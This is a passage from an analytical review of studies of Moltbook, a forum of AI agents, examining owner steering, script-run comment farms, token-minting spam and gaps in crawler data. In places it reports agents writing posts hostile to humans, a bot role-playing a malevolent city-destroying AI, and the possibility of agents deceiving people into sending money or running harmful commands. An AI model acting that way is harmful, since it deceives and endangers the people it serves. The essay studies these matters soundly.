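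This part of the paper matters most to the puppetry reading, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only four of the six first posters had enough posts to classify, and none of the four was autonomous. Four accounts drawn at random from the 9,838 in the full data would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), or about 29% of the time with the earlier data. The absence of autonomous first posters is thus roughly what one would expect if the themes had no special connection with owners.

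The keywords are also broad. A post counts as being about consciousness if it contains "awareness" or "existence", and as hostile to humans if it contains "humans are". The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an agent to have written on its own, though language models write such essays readily. Nothing connects this first post to the thousands of later ones with the same keywords. Agents with similar models could have started writing about consciousness without seeing that post.

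The declines after the restart don't show that owners were the cause either. All six themes became rarer, and "my human", which Li attributes to the platform, fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people. The forum's population had also changed. By Li's count, promotional posts rose from 20.1% of the total in the days before the breach to 28.0% in the days after the restart, while casual social posts fell by 59.8%. If different agents came back, the themes would shift even if owners had never prompted any of them. The sevenfold drop in hostile posts is harder to explain by a change in population, and is the best evidence in the table that a few people had kept a theme going.

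Li also estimates how long an owner's influence lasts once other agents reply. In threads started by irregular accounts, average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in the next level of replies. In threads started by regular accounts, it went from 67 words to 68 and then 38. Li fits a decay curve to each group and gets half-lives of 0.58 levels of conversation for irregular accounts and 0.72 for regular ones, and interprets them as a sign that agents quickly dilute what an owner contributed. But these figures measure the length of the text, and a 16-word reply can still repeat an owner's idea. Only 267 threads were deep enough to use.

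### The comment farm

The clearest case of steering in Li's data does not depend on a theory about heartbeats. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments Li collected from the first ten days, or 32.4%. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp (118,199) date from February 5, an average of 1.4 per second over the whole day.

The four accounts also appeared together on 877 posts, where the median gap between one account's comment and another's was 12 seconds. They mostly chose new posts with fewer than ten upvotes and commented an average of about 12 minutes after publication, compared with the usual 2.4 hours. Li infers that one person ran all four by script, probably to place comments where they would be seen. A single script is by far the simplest explanation for the short gaps, but several people using the same program could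 also produce them. After that day the accounts almost stopped commenting, and others took their place. One of these, ClaudeOpenBot, posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

Whatever its purpose, the farm is a serious problem for anyone using the corpus. One script produced about a third of Li's early comments, so any statistic computed over all of them partly describes that script. The share would be much smaller across the whole forum, which had 3.86 million comments by February 10, most of them outside Li's collection. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia had the same problem with the flooded posts they excluded.

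It is less clear how common such fleets were among the agents that posted. Li searched for groups of three or more accounts whose names differ only by a number or an ending such as "bot". These groups contained 6,823 of the 22,020 agents from the first ten days. The largest, coalition_node, had 167 members and almost certainly a single operator. But another group consists of 125 variants of "Gpt", a name that many people could have chosen independently.

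Li identified 18,651 X accounts belonging to owners, which implies an average of no more than three posting agents per owner, far below Wiz's 88. Nearly a third of these accounts had no followers, however, so one person may have held several. Large fleets existed, but most of the agents in Wiz's ratio seem to have been registered without ever writing anything.

A script can control an account without containing the text it posts. Li used embeddings to compare the farm's comments with those of 200 ordinary accounts. The farm's comments were more varied, although Li had expected one operator's output to be unusually uniform. The average similarity between two comments by the same account was 0.157 for the farm and 0.258 for the ordinary accounts.

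## The case that the text is mass-produced model output

A single script probably ran the comment farm. Its comments varied, but a language model could easily have produced that variation. On the third reading of Moltbook, much of the forum is produced the same way, by models continuing the text they are given, usually a personality file, a checklist and a feed full of similar posts. On this reading, the forum looks social because the models were trained on human writing and the checklist includes instructions to post and comment. This doesn't require agents to have formed a society or owners to have planned the posts.

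### Characters and continuations

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) made the conceptual version of this argument before Moltbook existed. It explains the behaviour of chatbots as role play. A language model takes a stretch of text, the context, and calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. Software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the context opens by describing a helpful assistant, a likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would write, so the model in effect plays that character. Later text can change the character by extending or overriding the description. The characters come from the training data and include the science-fiction AI that attacks people to protect itself.

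On Moltbook, the personality file describes a character and the feed provides the setting. If an agent's context identifies it as an AI on a site for AIs and then shows ten posts about machine consciousness, the model is likely to continue with an eleventh. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes an earlier bot that behaved much like this. In 2024 Lewis, a philosopher, created a character on the social app Butterflies and designed it to apply existentialism to itself. It posted pictures of a brooding metal figure in a beret, and within hours it had drifted into the role of a malevolent AI bent on destroying cities. Lewis pointed out to it that it could not write even a one-line program correctly, but this did not change its behavior.

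Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why such text is weak evidence of a settled view. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, but only gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object. A similar test for Crustafarianism would be to restart the same agent with the same files and feed, and see whether it founded the same religion. Nobody can run that test from the public record because it doesn't include the files.

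The role-play account has two limits here. It concerns base models, before companies train them further to act as assistants, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after that training. It also allows for agents to influence one another, because a model continues its context, and another agent's post in that context can affect what the model writes. Showing that the forum's text is mass-produced therefore requires evidence that agents mostly ignore the specifics of one another's posts.

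### Copies and stock phrases in the first days

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Holtz found that 93.5% of the comments had no reply, 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates, and 68.1% of the unique messages used language about identity.

The duplicates fit a cruder process than the one Shanahan and colleagues describe. A model that picks its words partly at random will rarely write the same long message twice, and the most common message appeared 2,623 times. Two of the seven most common advertised a Trump-themed memecoin. Programs that send stored text are the likelier source. Holtz also found few near-copies, which a model paraphrasing a template would have produced. (Holtz states that the seven messages make up 16.1% of the total, but the listed counts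 add up to about 7.5%.)

The word frequencies have a similar problem. In ordinary English, the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. On the curve that Holtz fitted to Moltbook, it would appear only a fiftieth as often, which is a sign of formulaic text. But the fit includes all the duplicates, as well as loops that repeat one phrase tens of thousands of times.

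The identity figure of two thirds depends on a broad list of keywords, which an AI assistant drew up after reading samples. The list includes "think", "feel", "being" and "experience", so "I think this works" counts as a message about identity. "Consciousness" appears in about 6% of messages, and "my human", which Li traced to the platform's instruction file, appears in 9.4%. Agents wrote about being AI more than people would, as the role-play account predicts, but two thirds is far too high.

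The missing replies are better evidence that the text is mass-produced. Holtz collected the data the morning after the forum's busiest day so far, so some replies may have come later, but studies covering longer periods found the same pattern. Holtz leaves open whether the agents were imitating human social life or had a different form of social life of their own.

### Comments that could go under any post

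If agents only produce plausible forum text, their comments should fit one post about as well as another. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) tested this in *Interaction Theater*, using 3.5 million comments from the first three weeks. For about 50,000 comments, they measured the overlap in content words (leaving out words like "the") between each comment and its post, then subtracted the comment's average overlap with ten random posts. By this measure, 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post.

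A comment can address a post without repeating its words, so Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the test with embeddings. Among comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were still meaningfully closer to it than to random posts. Word overlap therefore misses some relevant comments, but most of those it classes as generic also look generic under embeddings. A language model classified 28% of a sample of 2,000 comments as spam and 22% as off-topic. These shares do not apply to the whole forum, because Shekkizhar and Earle drew three quarters of the sample from comments with no positive link to their post.

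Two of Shekkizhar and Earle's results count against the mass-production reading. First, replies to other comments were more specific than comments made directly on posts. Only 27% of replies shared no content words with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments on posts. Agents seem to respond better when they have a particular message to answer, though only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. Second, 67.5% of the agents with at least ten comments varied their wording from one comment to the next. This figure is shaky because it comes from a measure of how well two texts compress together. Shekkizhar and Earle reject that measure for comparing comments with posts because it is unreliable on short texts, and the median comment is only 22 tokens long.

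Moltbook's text is also more varied than one model's output. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an average text similarity of 0.225 for human discussions on Reddit, 0.321 for Moltbook and 0.458 for a simulation in which one model plays many personas. The comparison is loose, since the threads cover different subjects and Moltbook comments are about twice as long. But it suggests that different models and different owners' files add variety, though the text is still more uniform than human discussion.

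### Absent authors and missing arguments

Zerhoudi and colleagues make the fullest case that the text is mass-produced, using 40 days of records from Moltbook. In 91.4% of threads with at least one comment, the author of the post never commented. The researchers describe this as a share of authors, but they counted threads. According to research they cite, authors on Reddit take part in 30 to 40% of their own threads. Half of the first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds.

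Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This is weaker evidence about the agents than it seems, because most profiles are a short tagline about being an AI or an assistant, and 63.4% of all posts went to "general", which matches no particular interest. An agent that calls itself a coding assistant and writes about code in "general" would probably count as a mismatch. They did not apply the same measure to people.

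To find out whether agents argue, the researchers used a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that labels text instead of writing it. Other researchers had trained the classifier on public debates and social media conversations with known argumentative links. Given two messages, it labels the second as supporting the first, conflicting with it, rephrasing it or having no argumentative relation to it.

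| Label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No relation | 64.55% |
| Support | 34.18% |
| Rephrasing | 1.26% |
| Conflict | 0.01% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues did not test the classifier's accuracy on Moltbook posts, and they say its fit to agents' text is unknown. The conflict figure suggests a poor fit. In about 640,000 pairs, 0.01% is fewer than a hundred conflicts, while Zhang and colleagues' figures imply more than two hundred real challenges in just five communities. The two studies sampled different exchanges, but the classifier probably misses a good deal of disagreement. "No relation" can also include real responses, such as a thank-you or a question, that don't argue for or against the post. A third of the pairs did have a supporting link.

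### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues' best evidence comes from testing whether changes to the agents' instructions caused changes in the forum, as they should if agents mainly carry out instructions. They had 41 archived copies of the instruction files: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md, a later file of limits on agents. They found six changes by comparing successive copies, then usually compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after it.

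| Date (2026) | Change | Type | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Hard limit | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Timing | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | Hard limit | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
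| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Written rule | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| February 25 | Puzzle for new posts; looser advice on following | Hard limit and advice | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About March 1 | New checklist, including a rule against posting only because time has passed | Checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits take effect immediately, while soft advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. For example, skill.md recommended upvoting from early on, but the researchers say agents rarely upvoted because the checklist left it out. If they are right, this would strongly support the mass-production reading, because the forum's social habits would depend on a few text files that one company can edit overnight.

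The limit on new agents took effect on February 8, but other things changed on the forum in the same weeks. Comments had peaked at 2.2 million in a day between February 4 and 6, partly because of scripts such as the farm that Li found. On February 11 and 12, agents wrote fewer than 10,000 comments a day, while posts rose to almost 149,000. Comparing the weeks before and after the limit therefore also captures a forum-wide shift from comments to posts. If the first-day actions are all posts and comments, comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the 20 that the limit allowed. Posts per new agent barely changed and averaged 3.6, above the supposed maximum of 3. The limit probably had some effect, but it can't account for the whole drop.

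The cryptocurrency rule looks even weaker. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83%, but their share of the posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Those figures imply that "general" had about 59,400 posts a day before the rule and 11,700 after it, so posts on other topics fell by about 79%, nearly as much as crypto posts. The surge in posts on February 11 and 12 was over, and most of the decline would have happened without the rule.

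The last two changes are hard to separate. On February 25 the platform both introduced the puzzle and loosened its advice on following, and the new checklist appeared about a week later. Posts nearly tripled in that week, then halved in March but remained above their level before February 25. The end of a temporary surge would therefore explain the drop about as well as the new rule. The Wayback Machine first captured the new checklist on March 5, and the study has only four days of data after that.

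Those four days also provide a direct test of whether agents follow the checklist. The new version made replying to activity on the agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that this change needed more time to work, which is possible. The new version also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. Glama's summary, however, lists upvoting among the checklist's steps in early February, a month before Zerhoudi and colleagues say it was added.

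Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the models the habits that survived all six changes, such as similar profiles and an agreeable tone. They infer this by elimination, but owners' files that nobody edited would also produce stable habits. They include the absence of authors among these habits, although elsewhere they attribute it to the checklist.

The link between instructions and behaviour is clearest in the choice of community. The platform's posting examples all use "general", and Holtz found 67.8% of posts there in the first days, before the flood of automated cryptocurrency posts. However, nobody has compared these agents with a group that kept the old instructions while the rest of the forum changed. The study therefore makes it plausible that the instruction files influence behaviour on the forum, but cannot show how strongly.

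### Moltbook and early Reddit

A human baseline helps separate behavior peculiar to agents from behavior common to young forums. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit starting in January 2008, when Reddit first let users create communities. The researchers converted post titles and community names into embeddings and measured the distances between them. They also grouped communities that shared more commenters than chance would predict, and checked whether each group covered similar subjects.

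| Average | Reddit, 2008 | Moltbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between a community's name and its posts | 0.461 | 0.552 |
| Distance between communities | 0.662 | 0.615 |
| Similarity of communities within a group | 0.609 | 0.426 |
| The same, with communities shuffled at random | 0.344 | 0.347 |

Moltbook's communities were more alike and fit their names less well, and the fit worsened over the six months. Accounts also returned comments less often. Only one pattern of links among three accounts was more common on Moltbook, in which one account commented on two others, neither of which commented back or on the other.

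These results partly support the mass-production reading. Agents commented across related communities more than expected by chance, but the excess over the shuffled value was only about 30% of Reddit's. A community's subject was therefore connected to which accounts visited it, whether through an owner's instructions or the agent's own history.

Posts within a single Moltbook community were also more alike than on Reddit. This seems to contradict Zerhoudi and colleagues, who sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities they could test covered most of the topics. Both findings can be true if agents write about different topics in similar ways.

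Reddit in 2008 also differed from Moltbook in a way unrelated to agents. Many Reddit posts were links, with titles that described pages elsewhere on the web, so part of Reddit's variety may have come from those pages. Di Ciocco and colleagues acknowledge that the two platforms belong to different historical and technological settings.

### Formulaic people and real consequences

People also post formulaically. They write "great post" under texts they have skimmed, and they copy jokes and advertisements. This is a good objection to figures that have no human baseline. Shekkizhar and Earle found that only about a third of the words in a thread's fifteenth comment were new to the thread, but the share of new words would fall somewhat in any thread, because later comments reuse common words. The objection has less force against Di Ciocco and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, who measured human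 posts in the same way and still found large gaps between agents and people. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) examines whether agents' participation differs in kind from people's or is an extreme version of it.

Another reply is that some agents do more than continue a familiar script. Lewis presents three Moltbook agents that described their own memory limits, drew conclusions from them and, on Lewis's account, wrote the results back into their files. Agents also adapted the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate hadith (reports about the Prophet Muhammad) into a way to vet add-ons and check memories. The Butterflies character did nothing like this. However, three agents cannot show what is typical, and a public corpus contains only what agents wrote about their files, not the files themselves. Shanahan and colleagues would also expect a model to describe its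 architecture if its prompt and training data covered the subject. But if the agent edits its files, the role it is playing will carry over into its next run.

Role play can also have real effects. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a person it deceives into sending money loses real money, whatever character the model was playing. An agent that runs a harmful command because a post made it the likely next step would also cause real harm. Evidence of such effects on Moltbook is thin. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 12,470 different Ethereum addresses from the posts and comments, and 3,529 of them had at least one recorded transaction. But in a preliminary sample, several of the transactions took place well before the post or comment that mentioned the address.

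## How much of the forum the datasets capture

All three readings of Moltbook rely on counts of posts and comments, but no dataset includes every post and comment. Those missing are not a random sample, so the gaps can distort percentages as well as totals.

### Where crawlers lose data

A crawler, the program that collects a corpus, requests posts from Moltbook's API one batch at a time. Each batch comes with a cursor, which marks where the next batch starts. The crawler has to request the comments on each post separately. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reports that the API accepts about 100 requests a minute and returns roughly 100 comments per request.

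The rate limit allows 144,000 requests a day. On February 9, the busiest day for posts, agents published 371,221, so requesting the comments on each post once would have taken more than two and a half days. A crawler can skip posts that list no comments, but long threads are still hard to capture in full. Ayan requested comments in several sort orders where the API allowed it, but still captured only a sample of the comments in threads that had thousands. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler retrieved 25,786 comments from a post that had 99,463 by the platform's count.

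Crawlers miss nested replies more easily than comments made directly on a post, because the API doesn't let them page through deep threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues got only some of these replies at first, then re-collected 7,243 heavily commented posts in full, about 1.4% of the posts with comments. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that comments without a recorded parent are direct replies to the post rather than mislabelled nested replies, but this doesn't rule out missing replies. Long threads may therefore look flatter in the data than they were on the forum. This should barely affect the typical thread, which has only two commenters.

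The API also returns an agent's profile only to a crawler that already has the agent's name, so accounts that never wrote anything are hard to find. The 175,036 agents in Ayan's dataset are about 6% of the 2.8 million that Moltbook claimed in March. A percentage of "agents" in these studies is therefore usually a percentage of the agents that wrote something.

In Li's corpus, the author field is blank for 174,282 of 447,043 comments (39%). Li suspects automated commenting by the platform or deliberate concealment, though deleted accounts might also explain the blanks. These comments add to the forum's volume, but researchers can't use them to link one account to another.

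Outages also cause gaps, and the dates of the main one are uncertain. Li gives its length as 44 hours, which would fit if it started on February 1 instead of January 31. Even then, the forum can't have been offline the whole time, because Li's data include 101 comments by the comment-farm accounts on February 2. A crawler that fails for a day leaves the same gap as a forum that goes offline, and researchers can tell which happened only from the crawler's log.

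### Totals that disagree

Two other corpora help to check the totals. For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) scraped the forum's first twelve days. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The table gives the coverage each paper reports.

| Corpus | Period (2026) | Posts | Comments | Stated coverage |
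|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 13,875 | 115,031 | – |
| *Behind the Prompt* | January 28 to February 8 | 370,737 | 3,882,705 | 51.7% of posts |
| Li | January 27 to February 10 | 226,938 | 447,043 | All posts, 11.6% of comments |
| Zhang and colleagues | January 28 to February 17 | 7.9 million | 10.7 million | – |
| Feng and colleagues | January 27 to February 28 | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | – |
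| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January 27 to March 9 | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | – |
| Ayan | January 27 to March 29 | 2,194,643 | 11,248,895 | 92.8% of posts, 78.8% of comments |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | First eight months | Over 4 million | 19 million | – |

The 7.9 million posts that Zhang and colleagues report by February 17 are inconsistent with other totals. Over 21 days they would average about 376,000 a day, more than Ayan found on the busiest single day. The platform reported 2,364,747 posts on March 29. Moltbook could have deleted millions of posts in between, but *Behind the Prompt* puts the platform's total at about 717,541 when its collection ended, around February 8, so agents would have had to add some 800,000 posts a day for the next nine days to reach 7.9 million.

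Repeated copies are a more likely explanation, because a crawler that revisits a feed can save the same post each time. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The results of Zhang and colleagues should be unaffected either way, because their main comparison with Reddit uses five communities with fewer than 20,000 posts in total.

Li's total has the opposite problem. Li describes the posts as complete up to February 10, but Ayan counted more posts on February 9 alone than Li's whole dataset contains, and the total in *Behind the Prompt* implies that Li has less than a third of the posts. Li's 11.6% coverage of comments is probably too high as well, because it is a share of 3.86 million comments, and Ayan dates 4.4 million to February 5 alone. Li may have added up the comment counts attached to the collected posts, which would leave out every comment on a missing post. Half of Ayan's comments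 date from the first nine days, so Li's coverage is at most about 8%.

A corpus can also miss most of a single event. The highest daily total Zerhoudi and colleagues report is just under 149,000 posts, on February 11 or 12, so their corpus must lack at least 222,000 of the posts Ayan found for February 9. Transactional posts made up 96% of that day's total. Most of these were token-minting posts, which are short pieces of machine-readable text that claim units of a cryptocurrency token.

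Merging datasets helps if their crawlers missed different posts. But MoltNet, which runs to February 28, has fewer comments than *Behind the Prompt* had by February 8. Ten crawlers that face the same limits will tend to miss the same comments. Feng and colleagues also say they could clearly identify the author and community of each post in their dataset, so a merged corpus may leave out posts with incomplete records.

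The overlap between datasets could help estimate how many posts the forum has. Suppose one crawler finds 600,000 posts, another finds 500,000, and 300,000 appear in both. The second crawler found half of the first one's posts, so it probably found about half of all posts, which implies a total of about a million. The estimate is too low if both crawlers tend to find the same kinds of posts.

### Reciprocity with missing links

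Reciprocity is especially sensitive to missing data because it depends on two links. Losing either one makes an exchange look one-sided.

Suppose that a share r of all links between accounts are returned, and that a crawler keeps each link with probability q, regardless of which others it keeps. Out of L links, it keeps about qL. A kept link still looks returned only if the crawler also kept the link in the other direction, so

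measured reciprocity = r · q.

If q is 11.6%, Li's stated coverage of comments, a true reciprocity of 20% would look like 2.3%.

The published values for Moltbook vary widely. Ayan quotes Holtz's figure as 19.7%, while Li found 1.09%, Feng and colleagues 2.9%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%. Dividing Li's value by 11.6% gives 9.4%, so random loss could explain a good part of the gap between Li's figure and Holtz's. It explains less of the gap between Holtz's figure and that of Zerhoudi and colleagues. They had 6.7 million comments, at least 47% of the 14.3 million that the platform reported on March 29, so the same correction would raise their figure to no more than about 7%.

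The formula doesn't fit Li's data well, however, because an agent may comment on another's posts several times, and the dataset includes the link if the crawler finds any one of those comments. At 11.6% coverage, a link made up of three comments would be included about 31% of the time.

Li also sampled whole threads instead of single comments, favouring threads with 20 to 100 comments after February 5. When two agents comment on each other's posts, the corpus contains both links only if Li sampled both threads. It probably will if both agents write popular posts, but if only one does, the exchange will probably look one-sided. Measured reciprocity could therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

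The 11.6% may not apply to Li's network. The network has 22,620 accounts, close to the 22,020 agents in the first ten days of data and far below the 55,932 in the full corpus. It may therefore come mainly from those ten days, when Li tried to collect every comment.

Measured reciprocity also depends on definitions. Li counts a link from A to B only if A comments on a post by B. If B replies to that comment in the same thread, which is the easiest way to respond, the reply doesn't count as a returned link. Li calculates reciprocity as a share of links, as do Zerhoudi and colleagues. Li found 371 mutual pairs, which contain 742 of the 68,207 links, or 1.09%. As a share of connected pairs of accounts, reciprocity in the same data would be 0.55% for Li and about 1.7% for Zerhoudi and colleagues. Feng and colleagues describe their 2.9% as mutual commenting between pairs of agents, which could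 mean a share of links or a share of pairs.

Comparisons with people have the same difficulty. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a figure of 22% for Twitter, but this is the share of follower relationships that are mutual, and following someone back takes less effort than commenting on their posts.

The dates probably explain some of the remaining difference. Holtz studied 6,159 agents on a forum with fewer than 14,000 posts, while the dataset used by Zerhoudi and colleagues included more than 120,000 authors. Two agents are more likely to meet again by chance on a small forum. We can reasonably conclude that few links were mutual after launch, but the published figures don't show that reciprocity fell from 19.7% to about 3%.

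### Posts deleted before the crawl

Deletion can bias a corpus even if few posts disappear overall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hostile, and half of these are deleted before the crawler arrives, along with 5% of the other 9,900. The corpus then contains 50 hostile posts and 9,405 others, so the hostile share is 0.53% instead of 1%.

A change in which posts the platform deletes could also look like a change in what agents write. The share of hostile posts in Li's data fell sevenfold after the outage. Deletion alone could explain this drop only if the platform had started removing about six in seven hostile posts before the crawler reached them. Nothing suggests that it did, but Li's data can't rule it out.

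Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the platform's own deletion and spam flags. Only posts that the API still returned could carry the deletion flag, so it misses those that had already disappeared completely. They report that 10.0% of posts and 1.1% of comments were flagged as spam, but they don't say how many posts were flagged as deleted.

By their count, 64.1% of the posts in "general", or about 533,000, were automated minting posts, but only 131,657 posts in the entire corpus were flagged as spam. Even if all of those were minting posts in "general", the platform failed to flag about three quarters of the minting posts there. Removing flagged posts is therefore a poor way to clean the corpus.

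A dataset can also contain posts that were never visible on the forum. In the week after the platform introduced its puzzle on February 25, 66.8% of posts had the verification status "pending". Total posts rose by 160% from the week before, but verified posts rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Much of the increase may therefore have been posts that other agents never saw. The status is hard to interpret, though, because 60.3% of posts were already marked "verified" in the week before the puzzle.

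Repeated crawls would let researchers calculate how quickly different kinds of posts disappear. If a post appears in one crawl but a direct request for it fails in the next, somebody has probably removed it. Repeated crawls would also capture late comments and changes in votes. They can't recover posts that vanished before the first visit, so that visit has to come early. If hostile posts had a half-life of one day, an hourly crawler would miss only about 1.4% of them, because its first visit would come 30 minutes after publication on average.

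Researchers could look for deletions by comparing separate datasets from different dates, such as those used in MoltNet. But if a post is missing from the later dataset, the crawler may just have missed it.

### Token-minting posts

Even a complete corpus can mislead if most of its posts are not meant for discussion. Ayan classed 1,378,864 posts, or 62.8%, as transactional. Most of these used MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers adapted from one used on Bitcoin. An agent posts a short line that names a token and an amount. A separate program reads the forum and credits the tokens to the agent's account, and the agent can then claim them if it is linked to a cryptocurrency wallet. The other transactional posts include commands to launch new tokens and posts that register wallets.

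Removing these posts changes the picture of the forum considerably. The last row of the table follows from Ayan's counts.

| | All posts | Without transactional posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 28.0% | 61.3% |
| Comments per post | 5.13 | 11.54 |
| Median length in characters | 107 | 630 |
| Share of posts in "general" | 63% | About 58% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues instead estimate that without the minting spam, "general" would drop from 63% of all posts to about 23%. They appear to have removed the spam from "general" but not from the forum's total. Removing it from both gives about 38%. Ayan's figure is higher partly because it also excludes the large communities devoted to minting.

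Ayan used software to group the remaining 815,779 posts by similarity. Of these, 29% were about AI tools and coordination between agents, 11% about cryptocurrency and finance, 9% about the platform itself, and 7% about consciousness and identity. That last group makes up about 2.6% of all posts, far below the two thirds of messages that Holtz counted as identity language using a broad keyword list.

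Only 3.7% of agents wrote both transactional and other posts, which Ayan takes as evidence of two largely separate populations. The 28.7% of agents that posted only once couldn't have done both, but even among the rest the overlap is only about 5%. Ayan also reports that 58% of the agents that wrote both began with a transactional post, and describes this as movement towards conversation. That is weak evidence of a shift, because minting was most intense early on.

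Minting could also explain some results that researchers have attributed to owners or instructions. On February 9, the day after Moltbook limited new agents, 73,750 agents made their first post. Accounts set up to mint tokens probably commented very little, so their arrival could explain much of the drop in comments per new agent that Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the limit.

The falling theme shares in Li's data could have a similar cause. If half of the posts after the restart were minting posts, the share of every other theme would halve even if agents wrote about it as often as before. Li's corpus contains some minting posts, so this dilution may explain part of the smaller declines, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall in hostile posts.

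However, minting explains less about reciprocity than Ayan suggests. Ayan argues that earlier studies found shallow threads and low reciprocity largely because they mixed transactional and non-transactional activity. But 83.7% of comments were on non-transactional posts. If links are distributed in the same way, removing the transactional ones would raise a reciprocity of 3.3% to at most about 4%. Feng and colleagues date 59.7% of the minting posts in their corpus to February 9, more than a week after Holtz's data end, so minting probably had little effect on Holtz's results.

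### Posts, accounts and owners

A percentage also depends on what researchers count. The four accounts in the comment farm wrote about a third of the early comments in Li's dataset but were only 0.02% of agents. If one person ran all four, that person was about 0.005% of the owners Li identified. Comment counts show what a reader would find on the forum, account counts better show how common a behaviour is among agents, and owner counts show how many people's choices may have contributed to it.

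The shares of posts, accounts and owners involved in a behavior can differ widely. Suppose that one owner runs 100 accounts that each post one manifesto, while 100 other owners each run one account that posts nine ordinary messages. Manifestos make up 10% of the posts, but half of the accounts wrote one, and fewer than 1% of the owners were involved. An alignment study that reported only the share of accounts would make one person's project look like a widespread tendency among the agents.

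Feng and colleagues report that agents wrote an average of 137.8 comments and 7.0 posts, but they appear to have calculated these averages over different groups of agents. Their corpus has 3,156,286 comments and 148,335 agents, or about 21 comments per agent. The higher average makes sense only if they divided the comments among the roughly 22,900 agents that commented, and the posts among nearly all agents. Overall, the corpus has about three times as many comments as posts, not twenty times as many.

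Counting agents per owner would be the most useful way to detect large fleets, but it is also the least reliable. Wiz's database showed an average of 88 registered agents per owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found that all but eight of the 106,916 X handles linked to agent profiles were linked to only one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But someone with 50 disposable handles would be counted as 50 owners, and 71.1% of the handles in the study had a default picture and no biography.

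### Launch week and later months

Most early studies describe a forum that soon changed. In Li's data, 9.2% of classified accounts had regular posting times between January 30 and February 2. The share rose to 47.9% for February 3 to 6, then fell to 39.3% for February 7 to 10. Researchers who each studied a different one of these periods could have reached very different conclusions about how many agents ran on a timer.

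The set of active agents changed too. Of the 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the first ten days, 474 posted nothing in the days added later. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped by March 9. They count an agent as stopped if it wrote nothing in the last two days, which includes many that posted once a week, so the figure is not comparable with the 50 to 60% of new users that they say Reddit communities keep beyond the first week.

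A longer corpus doesn't solve this problem by itself, because much of the activity came early. Ayan's data cover 61 days, but half of the comments were made in the first nine days and half of the posts in the first sixteen, so an average over the whole period mostly reflects the first few weeks. For example, minting posts make up most of the total, but by March agents were publishing minting posts and other posts at similar daily rates.

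Monthly figures, such as those of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, avoid this problem, but they don't show why the forum changed. By August, the only agents still active were those whose owners had kept them running, the platform had rewritten their instructions several times, and some owners had probably switched to newer models.

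## Can an outsider tell whether an owner directed a post?

Even a complete corpus would not contain the owners' instructions, so researchers must infer from public data which posts an owner directed. They disagree about whether this is possible. Li believes the right measurements can separate human-influenced accounts from autonomous ones. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no measurement of public data can determine whether an owner directed a particular post.

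### A hidden instruction for every post

Zerhoudi and colleagues give each post a hidden variable z, which is 1 if a person directed the post and 0 if the agent produced it on its own. An observer sees only the text, time, community, votes and replies. For any post an agent wrote unprompted, its owner could instead have told it privately to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time, and the same post could have resulted. Both values of z therefore fit everything the observer can see. Statisticians call such a variable non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind does not help determine it.

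The paper presents this as a conjecture, with a supporting argument but no formal proof. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to the exact words of a post, but Zerhoudi and colleagues simplify by using only the two extremes, because finer distinctions would be hopeless if even those look alike.

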